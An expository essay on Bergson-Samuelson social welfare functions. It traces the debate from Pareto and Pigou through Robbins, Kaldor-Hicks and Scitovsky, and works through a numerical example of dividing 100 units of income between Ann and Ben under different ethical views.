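# Bergson-Samuelson Social Welfare Functions and the Ethical Choice Among Pareto-Efficient Outcomes

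## What Pareto efficiency settles and what it leaves open

A Bergson-Samuelson social welfare function ranks the possible ways of sharing out a society's goods according to a stated ethical view. The American economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson developed it in works of 1938 and 1947. It belongs to welfare economics, the branch of economics that evaluates economic arrangements and policies. An arrangement is Pareto-efficient, a better-known idea named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, when nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The function is needed because a great many arrangements usually meet this condition, including some that leave one person with everything. Choosing among them takes an ethical judgement, and economists have disagreed since the 1930s about where that judgement should come from.

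### Rankings, numbers and comparisons

An allocation is a complete statement of what each person receives. For example, "six loaves and one bottle of wine for Ann, two loaves and three bottles for Ben" is an allocation, but "Ann gets more bread than Ben" is not, because it leaves the amounts open. Economists also speak of ranking outcomes or social states, which can include more than goods. An allocation is feasible if the available resources are enough to provide it.

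Each person has a preference ordering, a complete and consistent ranking of the alternatives. Completeness means that, of any two alternatives, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Consistency means that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water. The ordering does not show how strong these preferences are. If Ben finds tea only slightly better than coffee but loathes water, he has the same ordering as someone who prefers tea to coffee as strongly as coffee to water.

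Utility numbers represent such an ordering by assigning higher numbers to better-liked alternatives. If the numbers are ordinal, that is all they mean. *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value. Part I* (Hicks and Allen, 1934) illustrates this with five successive positions on a person's scale of preference, which could be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or equally well 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. Nothing in the person's behaviour would favour one series over the other. In the first series, the step from the fourth position to the fifth is as large as the step from the first to the second; in the other, it is three times as large. With ordinal utility, the question of which is right has no answer. With cardinal utility it does, because the sizes of the differences between numbers have meaning, as they do on a thermometer.

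Even cardinal utility numbers measure each person separately. Ann's scale and Ben's may use different units, with no way to convert between them, so comparing her situation with his also requires an interpersonal comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* separates comparisons of level (is Ann at least as well off as Ben?) from comparisons of units (does Ann gain twice what Ben loses?). Some interpersonal comparisons don't concern utility, such as "Ann has twice Ben's income", which anyone with access to their payslips can make.

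### What the Pareto test settles

The Pareto principle is the judgement that a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Applying it requires only individual orderings, with no comparison between people. A feasible allocation is Pareto-efficient when no such improvement is possible. Mornati (2013), in *Pareto optimality in the work of Pareto*, reports that Pareto similarly defined the maximum in his *Manual* of 1906 as a position from which any small move helps some people and harms others.

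When there are many goods, the test rules out a lot of allocations. In the example of the loaves and the wine, if Ann would give up three loaves for another bottle and Ben would part with a bottle for one loaf, both gain by trading a bottle for two loaves, so the original allocation was not efficient. Such trades run out only when both people would exchange bread for wine at the same rate, called the marginal rate of substitution. That rate must also match the rate at which producers can make more wine by baking less bread, or a change in production could still benefit somebody. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1942), the Polish economist Oscar Lange derived these conditions mathematically and pointed out that both rates are in principle observable. He thought the conditions contained most of the theorems of welfare economics, the exceptions being those about the best distribution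 of incomes.

### Ann, Ben and 100 units of income

A smaller example isolates that exception. Ann and Ben have 100 units of income to divide and nothing else to trade or produce. Ann receives a units and has utility uA = 2√a, while Ben receives b units and has utility uB = √b. We stipulate that these utilities are on a common scale, so Ann gets twice as much utility as Ben from any given income. With 25 units each, for example, her utility is 10 and his is 5. Nobody could infer this comparison from their behaviour, and some ethical views require it, but it isn't needed to determine which divisions are efficient.

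If Ann and Ben waste nothing, a + b = 100. Turning the two utility formulas round gives a = (uA/2)² and b = uB², and substituting these into the sum gives

(uA/2)² + uB² = 100.

This is the example's utility possibility frontier, the set of utility combinations that the efficient allocations reach. On a diagram, it is a quarter of an ellipse running from 20 for Ann and 0 for Ben to 0 for Ann and 10 for Ben. According to HET Website's *The Paretian System*, the French economist Maurice Allais introduced the frontier in 1943, and Samuelson independently hinted at it in 1947 and drew it in 1950.

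| Ann's income | Ben's income | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Units wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 45 | 45 | 13.4 | 6.7 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 98 |

A division is efficient exactly when it uses up all 100 units. When a + b = 100, any extra income for Ann has to come from Ben, who loses because his utility rises with his income, and the same holds with their roles reversed. When a + b is less than 100, either of them can have the remainder without making the other worse off. The frontier therefore includes 100 to 0 as well as 50 to 50.

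The curve's shape matters little. Numbering Ann's positions by a and Ben's by b preserves both orderings but makes the frontier a straight line. Numbering them by a² and b² also preserves the orderings but makes the frontier curve towards the origin. The efficient divisions are the same in all three cases. HET Website explains that the frontier has to slope downwards, but that an outward bulge means something only if utility is cardinal and comparable between people.

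Lange's method for finding an efficient allocation is to fix one person's utility and make the other's as high as possible. If Ben's utility is fixed at k, he needs k² units, Ann gets the rest, and her utility is 2√(100 − k²). With k = 0, Ann gets all 100 units; with k = 6, she gets 64 and Ben gets 36. Any k from 0 to 10 yields an efficient division, and the method provides no way to choose among them. In Lange's example of a rich man and a poor man, the efficiency conditions show when the poor man can gain more only at the rich man's expense, but the level at which the rich man's utility is fixed is arbitrary.

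### A partial ranking

The Pareto principle gives a partial ordering, which means it ranks some pairs of allocations and leaves others unranked. If income is counted in whole units, Ann and Ben can divide the 100 without waste in 101 ways. The principle ranks none of the 5,050 pairs of these divisions, because in every pair Ann is better off under one division and Ben under the other.

The Pareto principle does not rank every efficient allocation above every inefficient one. A division of 100 to 0 is efficient and 45 to 45 wastes ten units, but Ann is better off under the first and Ben under the second, so the principle leaves the pair unranked. The same is true of 100 to 0 and 1 to 1, even though 1 to 1 wastes 98 units. The principle does rank 45 to 45 below every full division that gives each of them at least 45, such as 50 to 50. In whole units there are eleven of these, and the principle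 does not rank the other ninety efficient divisions against 45 to 45.

The British economist John Hicks (1939) pointed out in a footnote to *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (Lange's paper took the same title) that people starting from an inefficient position can reach several optima without harming anyone, because they can divide the gain in different ways. Many other optima can be reached only if somebody loses, but Hicks insisted that these are "optimum positions all the same". So the fact that one allocation is efficient and another is not is no argument for preferring the first. The Pareto principle rules out choosing 45 to 45 over 50 to 50, which is better for both people, but it allows choosing 45 to 45 over 100 to 0.

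Few real policy decisions resemble the move from 45–45 to 50–50. Most public policies hurt some groups to benefit others, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* notes, the Pareto principle generally does not rank such changes. For example, a tax that takes Ann and Ben from 70–30 to 60–40 is a move along the frontier.

Competitive markets don't settle the choice among efficient allocations either. Under idealised conditions a competitive market leads to an efficient allocation, but which one depends on what people owned when trading began. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell objected to Pareto that there are infinitely many efficient allocations, and that the competitive outcome is only one of them and need not be socially satisfactory. A companion theorem shows that, under similar conditions, a government can bring about any efficient allocation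 through the market if it first redistributes what people own. Pareto had begun his inquiry hoping to demonstrate the superiority of a liberal economy, but by 1906, as Mornati recounts, he had concluded that pure economics could not decide between private property and collectivism.

### How the gap opened

Arthur Pigou, who led the Cambridge school in the early twentieth century, and others of his generation did not face this gap, because they were willing to compare satisfactions across people. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou reasoned from the law of diminishing utility. A rich person's last pound satisfies a less intense want than a poor person's, so a transfer from rich to poor "must increase the aggregate sum of satisfaction", provided that it does not shrink total income and that the two people have similar temperaments. If Ann and Ben both had utility equal to the square root of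 income, splitting 100 equally between them instead of giving it all to Ann would raise total utility from 10 to about 14.1.

Ann and Ben are not of similar temperament. At 50–50 an extra unit of income would add twice as much to Ann's utility as to Ben's, so Pigou's argument gives no reason to stop at equality. Pigou conceded that the case for transfers would be "seriously doubtful" if the rich were inherently better at turning income into satisfaction. But he argued that such differences come largely from circumstances, and that a higher income develops the capacity to enjoy it if it lasts long enough, for a generation if need be. That is a plausible guess about differences between social classes, but it does not help with two people who simply differ.

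Pigou did not think the practical case depended on such reasoning, and he saw little need for a theory of how to measure minds given the evidence of poverty. He cited a pre-war survey of working-class households in four industrial towns, in which 16 per cent of the people had incomes too low for adequate subsistence even if they spent them with perfect wisdom.

The theorists of the 1930s wanted a measure of utility but concluded that they didn't have one. They first gave up diminishing marginal utility, because it can't be inferred from a person's preferences over income levels. If we number Ann's income levels by their square roots, each extra pound adds less than the one before, but if we number them by their squares, each adds more. Both series fit her preference for more income over less, so her ordering can't show that an extra pound matters less to her when she is rich. Hicks and Allen,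 building on Pareto, replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, which was all that the theory of prices required. But that rate compares two goods for one person, so it couldn't replace Pigou's comparison of one good for two people. Hicks and Allen expected the old doctrines of public finance to return as a special case, resting on "a particular ethical postulate".

Economists also began to reject comparisons of utility between people. Hicks likened judging an economy by its members' satisfactions to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers, all working on different principles. One can combine the readings only by weighting them, and he saw no relevant reason to prefer any set of weights, including equal weights, to another. According to Ackerman (1997), the new doctrine by the end of the decade was that interpersonal comparisons of utility were neither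 necessary nor possible. Davis relates that most economists gave them up and turned their attention to Pareto optimality.

Whether this was progress is debatable. In *Were the Ordinalists Wrong About Welfare Economics?*, Cooter and Rappoport argue that the ordinalists changed the questions economists asked rather than answering the old ones better. That seems right about distribution. Nobody in the 1930s disproved the claim that a pound does more for a hungry family than for a rich one. Hicks and Allen showed that a theory of prices did not need this claim and that choices among goods could not prove it. Lionel Robbins, at the London School of Economics, drew the stricter conclusion that such comparisons had no place in economic science.

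Pareto himself went further in a 1913 paper, written as a sociologist. He let each member of society weigh everyone's gains and losses, and had the government weigh those opinions in turn with some objective end in view, such as the community's prosperity. Lange also looked to an agency of the organised community, and named Congress as an example. Hicks held that an investigator who substituted his own idea of what was good for society was acting as a prophet or a reformer and no longer as an economist. But someone or something must still set Ben's k. If no economist may do so, and the market only passes on whatever the starting distribution of property implies, then who or what should choose the point on the frontier remains an open question.

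## The view that economists should not choose among efficient outcomes

Lionel Robbins argued that choosing a point on the frontier is an ethical act, and that economic science can describe the options but cannot recommend one. He made this case in the last chapter of *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (Robbins, 1932), against Pigou's argument for transfers from rich to poor, which many other English economists accepted.

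### Robbins's two arguments

Robbins accepted diminishing marginal utility as a claim about one person but objected to using it to compare two people. If two economists disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask A or, if they distrust his answer, offer him the choice and watch. They cannot settle in the same way how A's satisfaction from £1,000 a year compares with B's from £2,000. A and B might each claim to enjoy their money more, a blood test would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", and neither A nor B can look into the other's mind.

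The theory of prices does not require comparing different people's satisfactions either. A customer compares a sixpenny loaf with the other things he could buy for sixpence, but nobody has to compare his satisfaction with the baker's.

Robbins admitted that people make such comparisons every day, but he regarded them as conventions. For taxation, Western democracies agree to assume that people in similar circumstances get equal satisfaction from equal incomes, much as their courts assume equal responsibility. Other societies have assumed otherwise, and no observation could refute somebody who claimed that his own caste had a greater capacity for satisfaction. Robbins thought the democratic convention a good one and firmly believed modern societies built on any other would be unstable. But in his view its defenders had to appeal to convenience or to ultimate moral standards, because science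 could not support it.

His other argument does not depend on any of this. Even if we could measure satisfaction and found that a transfer raised the total, it would not follow that a government ought to make the transfer, because someone could deny that society should pursue total satisfaction. Suppose an instrument confirmed that Ann gets twice as much utility as Ben from any given income. A utilitarian and an egalitarian could both accept this, but the utilitarian would want Ann to have the larger share, while the egalitarian might favour Ben because he gets less from each unit of income.

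Robbins applied the same reasoning to markets. "Equilibrium is just equilibrium," he wrote, however fully it satisfies demand. He was convinced that a minimum wage above the market level causes unemployment. But if a society knowingly accepted that unemployment to eliminate very low pay, he thought nothing in economics entitled anyone to call the policy uneconomical, because the word applies only to using more means than necessary for a given end.

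Robbins also had a practical reason for separating economics from ethics. He thought a committee of Bentham, Buddha, Lenin and the head of the United States Steel Corporation would probably never produce an agreed report on the ethics of charging interest, but might produce one on what happens when the state regulates the discount rate, "with Lenin perhaps dissenting". Economists can also show that two aims conflict. Robbins argued, for example, that a country cannot count on both stable prices and stable exchange rates when conditions abroad are changing at a different pace, so a government that tries for both will fail.

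### Advice without scientific authority

Many economists took this to mean that they should not give policy advice. Edwin Cannan, whose definition of economics Robbins had rejected, asked whether professors had to claim that they did not know what "better off" means. Scarantino shows in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science* that this complaint rests partly on a misreading. Robbins used "economic science" for something narrower than economics. An economist could give any policy advice as long as he did not present it as a scientific result, just as a botanist may have views on the layout of gardens.

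The economist Roy Harrod pressed Robbins on the point in 1938, and Robbins answered in a comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, that the practical differences between them were very slender. In passages that Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes from the comment, he described his own politics as "provisional utilitarianism" and said that political calculations which do not treat people as equals are mostly "morally revolting". He asked only that economists state the assumption, by saying that if people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, then this transfer increases social welfare.

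According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robbins explained in a 1981 lecture that he had never meant to dismiss normative questions, only to make clear that comparisons of welfare between people are normative. He placed policy in a separate branch that he called political economy, and Colander, in *What Was "It" that Robbins Was Defining?*, stresses that Robbins thought this branch must include value judgements. So Robbins's view allows an economist to recommend 50–50 for Ann and Ben, but not to claim that his training proves this is the right choice.

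The argument from observation looks the weaker of the two. L. M. Fraser objected in 1932 that all social knowledge is uncertain and that Robbins was asking for a degree of proof no social study could supply. The Oxford economist Ian Little later maintained that comparisons of satisfaction are ordinary empirical judgements, and Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends them on commonsense, conceptual and practical grounds. It's hard to believe that we have no evidence on whether a hundred pounds does more for a starving man than for a millionaire. Scarantino notes that Robbins also slid from calling these comparisons conventions to calling them value judgements, but a claim about two people's feelings may be very hard to check and still not be an ethical claim.

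None of this defeats the argument from "ought", because even if Little is right about the facts, somebody still has to decide how those facts should count. Mongin (2018) replies that Hume's rule against deriving "ought" from "is" has essentially no bearing on the strict separation of economics from ethics that Robbins wanted, but that reply concerns the boundaries of the discipline and does not provide a way to choose between 50–50 and 80–20.

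### Kaldor and Hicks

Harrod's challenge concerned the Corn Laws, the duties on imported grain that Britain repealed in 1846. Repeal made bread cheaper but cost landlords money, so it was not a Pareto improvement. To say that the public gained more than the landlords lost, an economist has to treat the people affected as equal in some sense, which Robbins had said was not science. Most policies raise the same problem, and Harrod concluded that if Robbins was right, the economist as an adviser was "completely stultified".

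Nicholas Kaldor, who had learned his economics from Robbins, proposed a test in 1939 for judging economic changes. A change from state X to state Y passes if what is available in Y could be redistributed so that somebody is better off than in X and nobody is worse off. Kaldor proposed the test because it requires no comparison between people. It depends only on whether each person would prefer one position to another, which Robbins had accepted as a matter of observation. Whether the gainers should actually compensate the losers was a political question, on which Kaldor thought an economist as such could hardly have an opinion.

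Hicks adopted the test in the same year. He had until recently believed that welfare economics was unscientific, but had come to find this view "rather a dreadful thing to have to accept". He argued that people run an economy to satisfy their wants, so economists can properly study how efficiently it does so. He compared economists to archaeologists, who can judge how well a flint tool does its job, rather than to geologists, who describe rocks. Any reform that changes prices harms the people on one side of some market. If an economist supposes that the treasury compensates them, he can judge the gain in efficiency separately and reach the same verdict whether he is a liberal or a socialist.

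A change from X to Y passes a second test, which later economists named after Hicks, if no redistribution of what is available in X would leave somebody better off than in Y and nobody worse off. HET Website explains this as a failed bribe, in which the people who would lose from the change cannot offer the others enough to give it up. If they could, staying in X with a side payment would be better for everyone than moving to Y. Lozada therefore words Hicks's criterion as a rule about when not to adopt a policy.

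The tests are easy to apply when there is only one good. The Pareto principle cannot rank the wasteful 45–45 against 100–0, but moving from 45–45 to 100–0 passes Kaldor's test, because Ann could give Ben 45 units and keep 55. The move also passes Hicks's test, because no division of 90 units gives Ann at least 100.

A costless transfer that takes Ann and Ben from 70–30 to 60–40 fails Kaldor's test, since Ben could compensate Ann only by returning all ten units, which would leave him with no gain. It passes Hicks's test, but so does the reverse transfer. Neither test can therefore rank the divisions that use all 100 units. The tests add to the Pareto principle by ranking many wasteful allocations below efficient ones, including efficient ones that are far more unequal.

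### The Scitovsky reversal

Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that Kaldor's test can contradict itself when there are two goods. Let (2,0) stand for two loaves of bread and no wine, and (0,1) for no bread and one bottle of wine. An economy can be in state A, which has two loaves and one bottle in total, or in state B, which has one loaf and two bottles.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
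| State A | (2,0) | (0,1) | (2,1) |
| State B | (1,0) | (0,2) | (1,2) |
| B's total, redistributed | (1,1) | (0,1) | (1,2) |
| A's total, redistributed | (1,0) | (1,1) | (2,1) |

Person 1 ranks (1,1) above (2,0) and (2,0) above (1,0). Person 2 ranks (1,1) above (0,2) and (0,2) above (0,1). Each would most like to have one of each good.

In a move from A to B, person 2 gains a bottle and person 1 loses a loaf. If person 2 then gave person 1 a bottle, person 1 would have (1,1), which he prefers to the (2,0) he had in A, and person 2 would have (0,1), as in A. Person 1 would be better off than in A and person 2 no worse off, so the move passes Kaldor's test.

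In a move from B to A, person 1 gains a loaf and person 2 loses a bottle. If person 1 then gave person 2 a loaf, person 2 would have (1,1), which he prefers to the (0,2) he had in B, and person 1 would have (1,0), as in B. This move therefore passes too, so each state is better than the other by the same test.

The trouble comes from assuming that one total is simply larger than the other. B's total leaves person 1 better off if person 2 gets only one bottle, but A's total leaves person 2 better off if person 1 gets only one loaf. The utility possibility frontiers of the two totals therefore cross. Which total is better depends on how people will share it, a question Kaldor had hoped to leave to politicians.

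Hicks's test does no better here. Because the move in each direction passes Kaldor's test, the move in the opposite direction fails Hicks's. So whichever state the economy is in, leaving it counts as an improvement by Kaldor's test but not by Hicks's.

Scitovsky proposed that a change should have to pass both tests. This removes the contradiction, but in the example neither move passes both, so A and B go unranked. The double test can also produce inconsistent rankings. In 1955 William Gorman constructed a case in which one state beats a second and the second beats a third, yet the first does not beat the third. Samuelson had proposed a stricter requirement in 1950, under which one state is better than another only if its frontier lies outside the other's at every point. This is consistent, but it cannot rank two states whose frontiers cross. Graaff (1989), in *Kaldor on Welfare*, thinks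 that Kaldor's test works best as a test of economic efficiency, and that to avoid contradictions an economist has to calculate the possible compensation for an imaginary economy with less productive capacity than the real one. That might make the test usable as a measure of efficiency, but it would not settle whether to approve a change that passes.

### Compensation that nobody pays

The ethical objection would stand even if the tests never contradicted themselves. Suppose that Ann and Ben have 50 units each, and a reform raises the total to 110, of which Ann gets 90 and Ben 20. The reform passes Kaldor's test because Ann could pay Ben 30 and keep 60. If she does pay, she is better off than before and Ben is no worse off, so the Pareto principle is enough to recommend the reform together with the payment. If she does not pay, Ben has 20 units instead of 50, and Ann's ability to compensate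 him does him no good. The test therefore adds to the Pareto principle only when the losers are not fully compensated.

*Welfare Economics* (1987), Allan Feldman's entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, retells a harsher example that Little gave in 1950. The richest man in England gains £1,000 million, while each of the million poorest men loses £900. The change passes the compensation test because the rich man could repay the total loss of £900 million and still have £100 million left.

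Little also saw that recommending a change because it passes the compensation test involves a value judgement, that a merely possible improvement for everyone is worth having. Kaldor and Hicks had removed comparisons of utility from their advice and assumed that no values were left in it. Scarantino reports that Robbins called the vast literature on compensation "effort which is largely wasted" in 1959, and said in 1981 that the new welfare economics had broken down as strict science. Robbins held his own side of the Corn Law question to the same standard. Asked how he would defend repeal, he appealed to wider markets and greater freedom of choice, which are ethical grounds as much as Harrod's were.

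Cost-benefit analysis applies the compensation idea by estimating how much each gainer would pay to have a project and how much each loser would pay to stop it. The analyst recommends the project if the gainers' total is larger. A person's willingness to pay depends on how much he wants something, but also on how much money he has.

Suppose two people each have utility equal to the square root of their income, one with an income of 100 and the other with 25, and a new park would add exactly 1 to the utility of whoever lives beside it. The richer person's utility from income is 10. He would pay up to 19 for the park, because the remaining 81 gives him a utility of 9 and the park adds 1. The poorer person's utility is 5, and by the same reasoning he would pay up to 9. If the town can build only one park, it would be built beside the richer person under an unweighted analysis, although both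 people would enjoy it equally.

Someone who follows Robbins may reject the stipulation because it compares the two people's utilities. But then he also has no basis for treating 19 units from one person as a greater benefit than 9 from the other. Hicks's objection to equal weights applies to sums of money too, because counting every pound equally is a decision about how much each person's wants matter.

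### How the defenders reply

In 1941 Hicks argued that if a society follows the compensation rule consistently, people who lose from one change will gain from another, and nearly everyone will be better off in the long run. Little answered that nothing guarantees this. Hicks's argument has some force where gains and losses fall more or less at random. If a town repairs whichever road carries the most traffic, it will disturb different streets in different years, and most residents will probably gain overall. But the argument fails where the rule repeatedly favors the same people. If the town in the example builds ten parks one at a time, and both people value each new park as much as they did the first, the unweighted rule will put all ten beside the richer person.

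The other main defence is that economists should find the projects that produce the largest total gain and leave the government to distribute it through taxes and benefits. This is attractive because, if a government is going to adjust taxes anyway, rejecting productive projects because better-off people gain from them may be a wasteful way of helping the poor. Hicks wanted economists to make a habit of considering every reform together with some measure of compensation, partly because past reforms had left "a roll of victims" and damaged the reputation of sound policy.

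Hicks held that the economist must judge a reform and its compensation together, because taxes affect production too. Users of his test often forget this condition. Suppose that taxing Ann enough to compensate Ben discourages so much work that the total falls from 110 to 98. No division of 98 units gives both of them the 50 they started with. The reform passes Kaldor's test if transfers are assumed to be costless, but no government could carry out the compensation. Hicks therefore expected that economists would have to reject many measures with small gains.

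The defence based on taxation is therefore sound when the government actually makes the transfers and the analyst counts their cost. But the analyst must then assess the policy and the transfers together. If the package harms nobody, the Pareto principle supports it, and if it harms some people to help others, whether to adopt it is an ethical judgement. If the government does not intend to make the transfers, the fact that it could is a poor reason to go ahead.

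Kaldor and Scitovsky had a more modest reply available, perhaps the best one according to the HET Website. The tests show what is economically possible, and policy-makers use their own values to decide which changes to make and whether to force the gainers to compensate the losers. Robbins could have accepted this reply, but it gives up the claim that passing the test is a sufficient reason for a policy. To make the remaining judgement, a policy-maker needs to know who gains and who loses as well as the net total.

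### What cost-benefit analysts do now

The tests are still used despite these criticisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that practitioners of cost-benefit analysis still commonly add up willingness to pay, and that economists who study industrial organisation and international trade often rely on similar criteria. In the economic analysis of law, Glick and Lozada find that most scholars say they take their definition of efficiency from Kaldor and Hicks. But they argue that in practice these scholars use an even more deficient measure, the older notion of consumer surplus, which is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay.

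Other analysts have moved away from the unweighted sum. Some multiply each person's willingness to pay by a distributional weight. Others evaluate the whole pattern of gains and losses with an explicit social welfare function, an approach that researchers were applying to particular policies in 2025. Both methods require the analyst to state how much a gain to one person counts against a loss to another. The unweighted sum implicitly gives everyone a weight of one, but analysts who use it seldom have to defend that choice.

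## The Bergson-Samuelson view: state the ethical judgement, then find the best allocation

Bergson put the ethical judgement into the analysis as an explicit assumption, then used economics to work out which allocation anyone who accepts it should consider best. Robbins, by contrast, wanted economists to keep ethical judgements out of their science, and Kaldor and Hicks hoped to give advice without making any. Bergson published the method in *A reformulation of certain aspects of welfare economics* (1938), while he was a Harvard graduate student using his birth name, Abram Burk.

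Samuelson, a fellow student, had read Pareto with Bergson. In *Abram Bergson*, a memoir of his friend, Samuelson recalled that neither could tell whether Pareto believed in a single optimum or in many. Bergson's paper gave them a clear answer. If individual preferences count, efficiency is necessary for an ethical optimum but not sufficient. In *Bergsonian welfare economics*, Samuelson (1981) wrote that the paper came "like a flash of lightning" to someone who knew the earlier literature and could make no sense of it.

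### Bergson's value propositions

Bergson's function E assigns a number E(x) to each allocation x, and a higher number means a better allocation. The numbers are ordinal. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, note that Bergson did not mention this, but his results don't depend on whether the numbers are ordinal. He wanted the conditions for a maximum, and the same allocation has the highest number under any rescaling that preserves their order.

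So far E could express any ethical view. Bergson restricted it with groups of value propositions, statements about which changes raise welfare, lower it or leave it unchanged. He matched each group to the conditions that earlier economists had derived.

Under one group, which concerns production, moving a machine or a piece of land from one firm to another matters only through its effect on what people consume and the work they do. Bergson used this to derive the conditions that Abba Lerner had stated for efficient production.

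Another group, the "Fundamental Value Propositions of Individual Preference", concerns consumption and work. Under these propositions, if Ben swaps some bread for some wine, is indifferent between the two bundles, and nobody else's situation changes, then social welfare doesn't change either. They lead to the requirement that everyone be willing to exchange bread for wine at the same rate.

The remaining group concerns distribution. If two people have equal shares of income and prices are fixed, a small transfer from one to the other leaves welfare unchanged. For Ann and Ben, this proposition points to a 50–50 split. It depends on their incomes and not their satisfactions, so it doesn't matter that Ann gets more utility from a given income.

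This arrangement lets an economist reject one group and keep the others. Someone who thinks Ann deserves more than Ben will reject the proposition about equal shares but can still accept everything that follows about production and exchange. Bergson could therefore show that schools of thought with different ideas about distribution shared most of their conditions.

He also used the method to criticise Pigou and the Cambridge school. Like Robbins, he objected that adding up everyone's satisfactions is itself a value judgement, so social welfare cannot be a purely factual notion. Fleurbaey and Mongin point out that he gave no ethical argument against doing so. In 1966 he wrote that a "rule of equity" determines the best distribution of income and defines what social welfare means in that sphere.

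### Whose ethics?

Samuelson restated the theory in chapter VIII of his *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947). He agreed with Robbins that ethical conclusions can't be verified the way scientific hypotheses are, but he still saw a role for welfare economics. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he called it "a legitimate exercise of economic analysis" to examine what follows from a value judgement, whether or not the economist shares it.

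The judgement could come from anyone, including a benevolent despot, a complete egotist or a misanthrope. Samuelson wrote that "any possible opinion is admissible", and required only that the opinion rank any two states of the economy and that its rankings be consistent with one another. Hammond relates in *The Economist as Social Physician* that Samuelson kept to this view in a 1954 paper on public spending, where he held that economics could not deduce the form of the function, which could have as many forms as there are ethical views.

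This view takes the ethical judgement from outside economics for two reasons. The first is Robbins's argument that no fact about production or preferences shows which point on the frontier is best. The second is that every ethical code is "imposed", an insight Samuelson credits to Bergson in his memoir, using a word borrowed from the economist Kenneth Arrow. A just person gives his second coat to a beggar because his creed requires it, not because he happens to feel like it that day. If that is right, a survey of people's likes would not produce an ethical ranking. Arrow himself wanted the social ranking to come from the citizens' rankings, and the two approaches have been in dispute ever since.

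If two advisers recommend different divisions and each states the ethical judgement behind the recommendation, a reader can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about what matters.

### When individual preferences count

Most economists add the premise that social welfare should respect individual preferences, which Samuelson called individualism. This premise combines the Pareto principle with the condition that E stays the same if everyone is indifferent to a change.

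The premise simplifies the function. Suppose two allocations give Ann the same utility and also give Ben the same utility, although one contains more bread and the other more wine. By the premise, E must be the same for both. Each combination of utilities therefore has only one value of E attached to it, and it is enough to know the utilities to find that value. This allows E to take the form

E(x) = W(U1(x), ..., Un(x)),

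where U1 to Un are the utilities of the n people and W rises whenever one of them rises and none falls. Bergson and Samuelson usually assumed as well that each person's utility depends only on his own goods and work, which excludes envy and sympathy.

Boadway and Bruce (1984) call individualism a weak value judgement, meaning that most people accept it. They call John Rawls's rule that inequalities must benefit the worst-off a strong one. But some ethical views conflict with individualism. A temperance campaigner might prefer the allocation with less wine even if Ann and Ben are indifferent. Someone who cares only about the gap between incomes would rank 1–1 above 51–49, although both people are far better off with 51–49. We can write either view as an E, but not as a W that rises with every person's utility.

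Samuelson thought this extra room was important. His memoir gives the example of a society that votes unanimously for a fair military draft although none of its young voters would volunteer. Another way to include such values is to treat ethically unacceptable states as if they were unachievable, and then rank the rest by individual preferences. Clifford Hildreth proposed this in 1953, according to Manski (2025) in *What is the General Welfare*.

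### The best division for Ann and Ben

With W in hand, finding the best allocation is a matter of calculation. Imagine that Ann and Ben have used up all 100 units, and consider moving a very small amount of income from Ben to Ann. Her utility is 2√a, so it rises at the rate 1/√a. His is √b, so it falls at the rate 1/(2√b). To find the effect on social welfare, multiply each of these rates by the amount that W changes when that person's utility changes by one unit:

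social value of extra income for Ann = (∂W/∂uA) × 1/√a

social value of extra income for Ben = (∂W/∂uB) × 1/(2√b)

If the value is larger for either Ann or Ben, moving income to that person raises W. At the best division no move can raise W, so the two values must be equal. The same reasoning applies to any number of people, so at the best division an extra unit of income must have the same social value whoever receives it. In a 1956 paper, Samuelson applied this condition to families as well as nations, since parents dividing a household budget face the same problem as a government. The condition can fail if the best division leaves somebody with nothing, because no more can be taken from him. It also requires W to change smoothly.

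The condition combines facts and values. The right-hand factor describes how much an extra unit benefits a person, and the left-hand factor expresses how much that benefit counts. Robbins's utilitarian and egalitarian could agree on the right-hand factor but disagree on the left-hand one.

Suppose first that W is the sum of utilities. An extra unit of utility then counts the same for both people, so the condition is 1/√a = 1/(2√b). This gives a = 4b, so Ann gets 80 units and Ben gets 20. Ann receives more because she gets more utility out of income, and transfers to her stop when her marginal utility has fallen to equal Ben's.

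If W is the product uA × uB, an extra unit of utility for Ann raises W by an amount equal to Ben's utility, and an extra unit for Ben raises it by an amount equal to Ann's. The condition becomes √b/√a = √a/√b, so a = b and the best division is 50–50.

Under maximin, only the lower of the two utilities counts. This W has a kink where the utilities are equal, so the condition does not apply there. Whenever the utilities differ, a transfer to the person with less utility raises W. W is therefore highest when 2√a = √b, which gives Ann 20 units and Ben 80. Ben gets more because he needs four times Ann's income to reach the same utility.

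| Ann's and Ben's incomes | Sum of utilities | Product of utilities | Lower utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–20 | 22.4 | 80 | 4.5 |
| 50–50 | 21.2 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 20–80 | 17.9 | 80 | 8.9 |
| 45–45 | 20.1 | 90 | 6.7 |
| 100–0 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |

W also removes the arbitrariness from Lange's method, because the ethical view now determines Ben's utility k. The value of k is about 4.5 for the sum, 7.1 for the product and 8.9 for maximin.

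All three functions rank the wasteful 45–45 above the efficient 100–0, although the Pareto principle does not rank the two. The best division under each function is still efficient, because W rises whenever somebody gains and nobody loses, so any wasteful division can be improved. But the sum and maximin each rank 45–45 above the other's best division, which is 20–80 under maximin and 80–20 under the sum.

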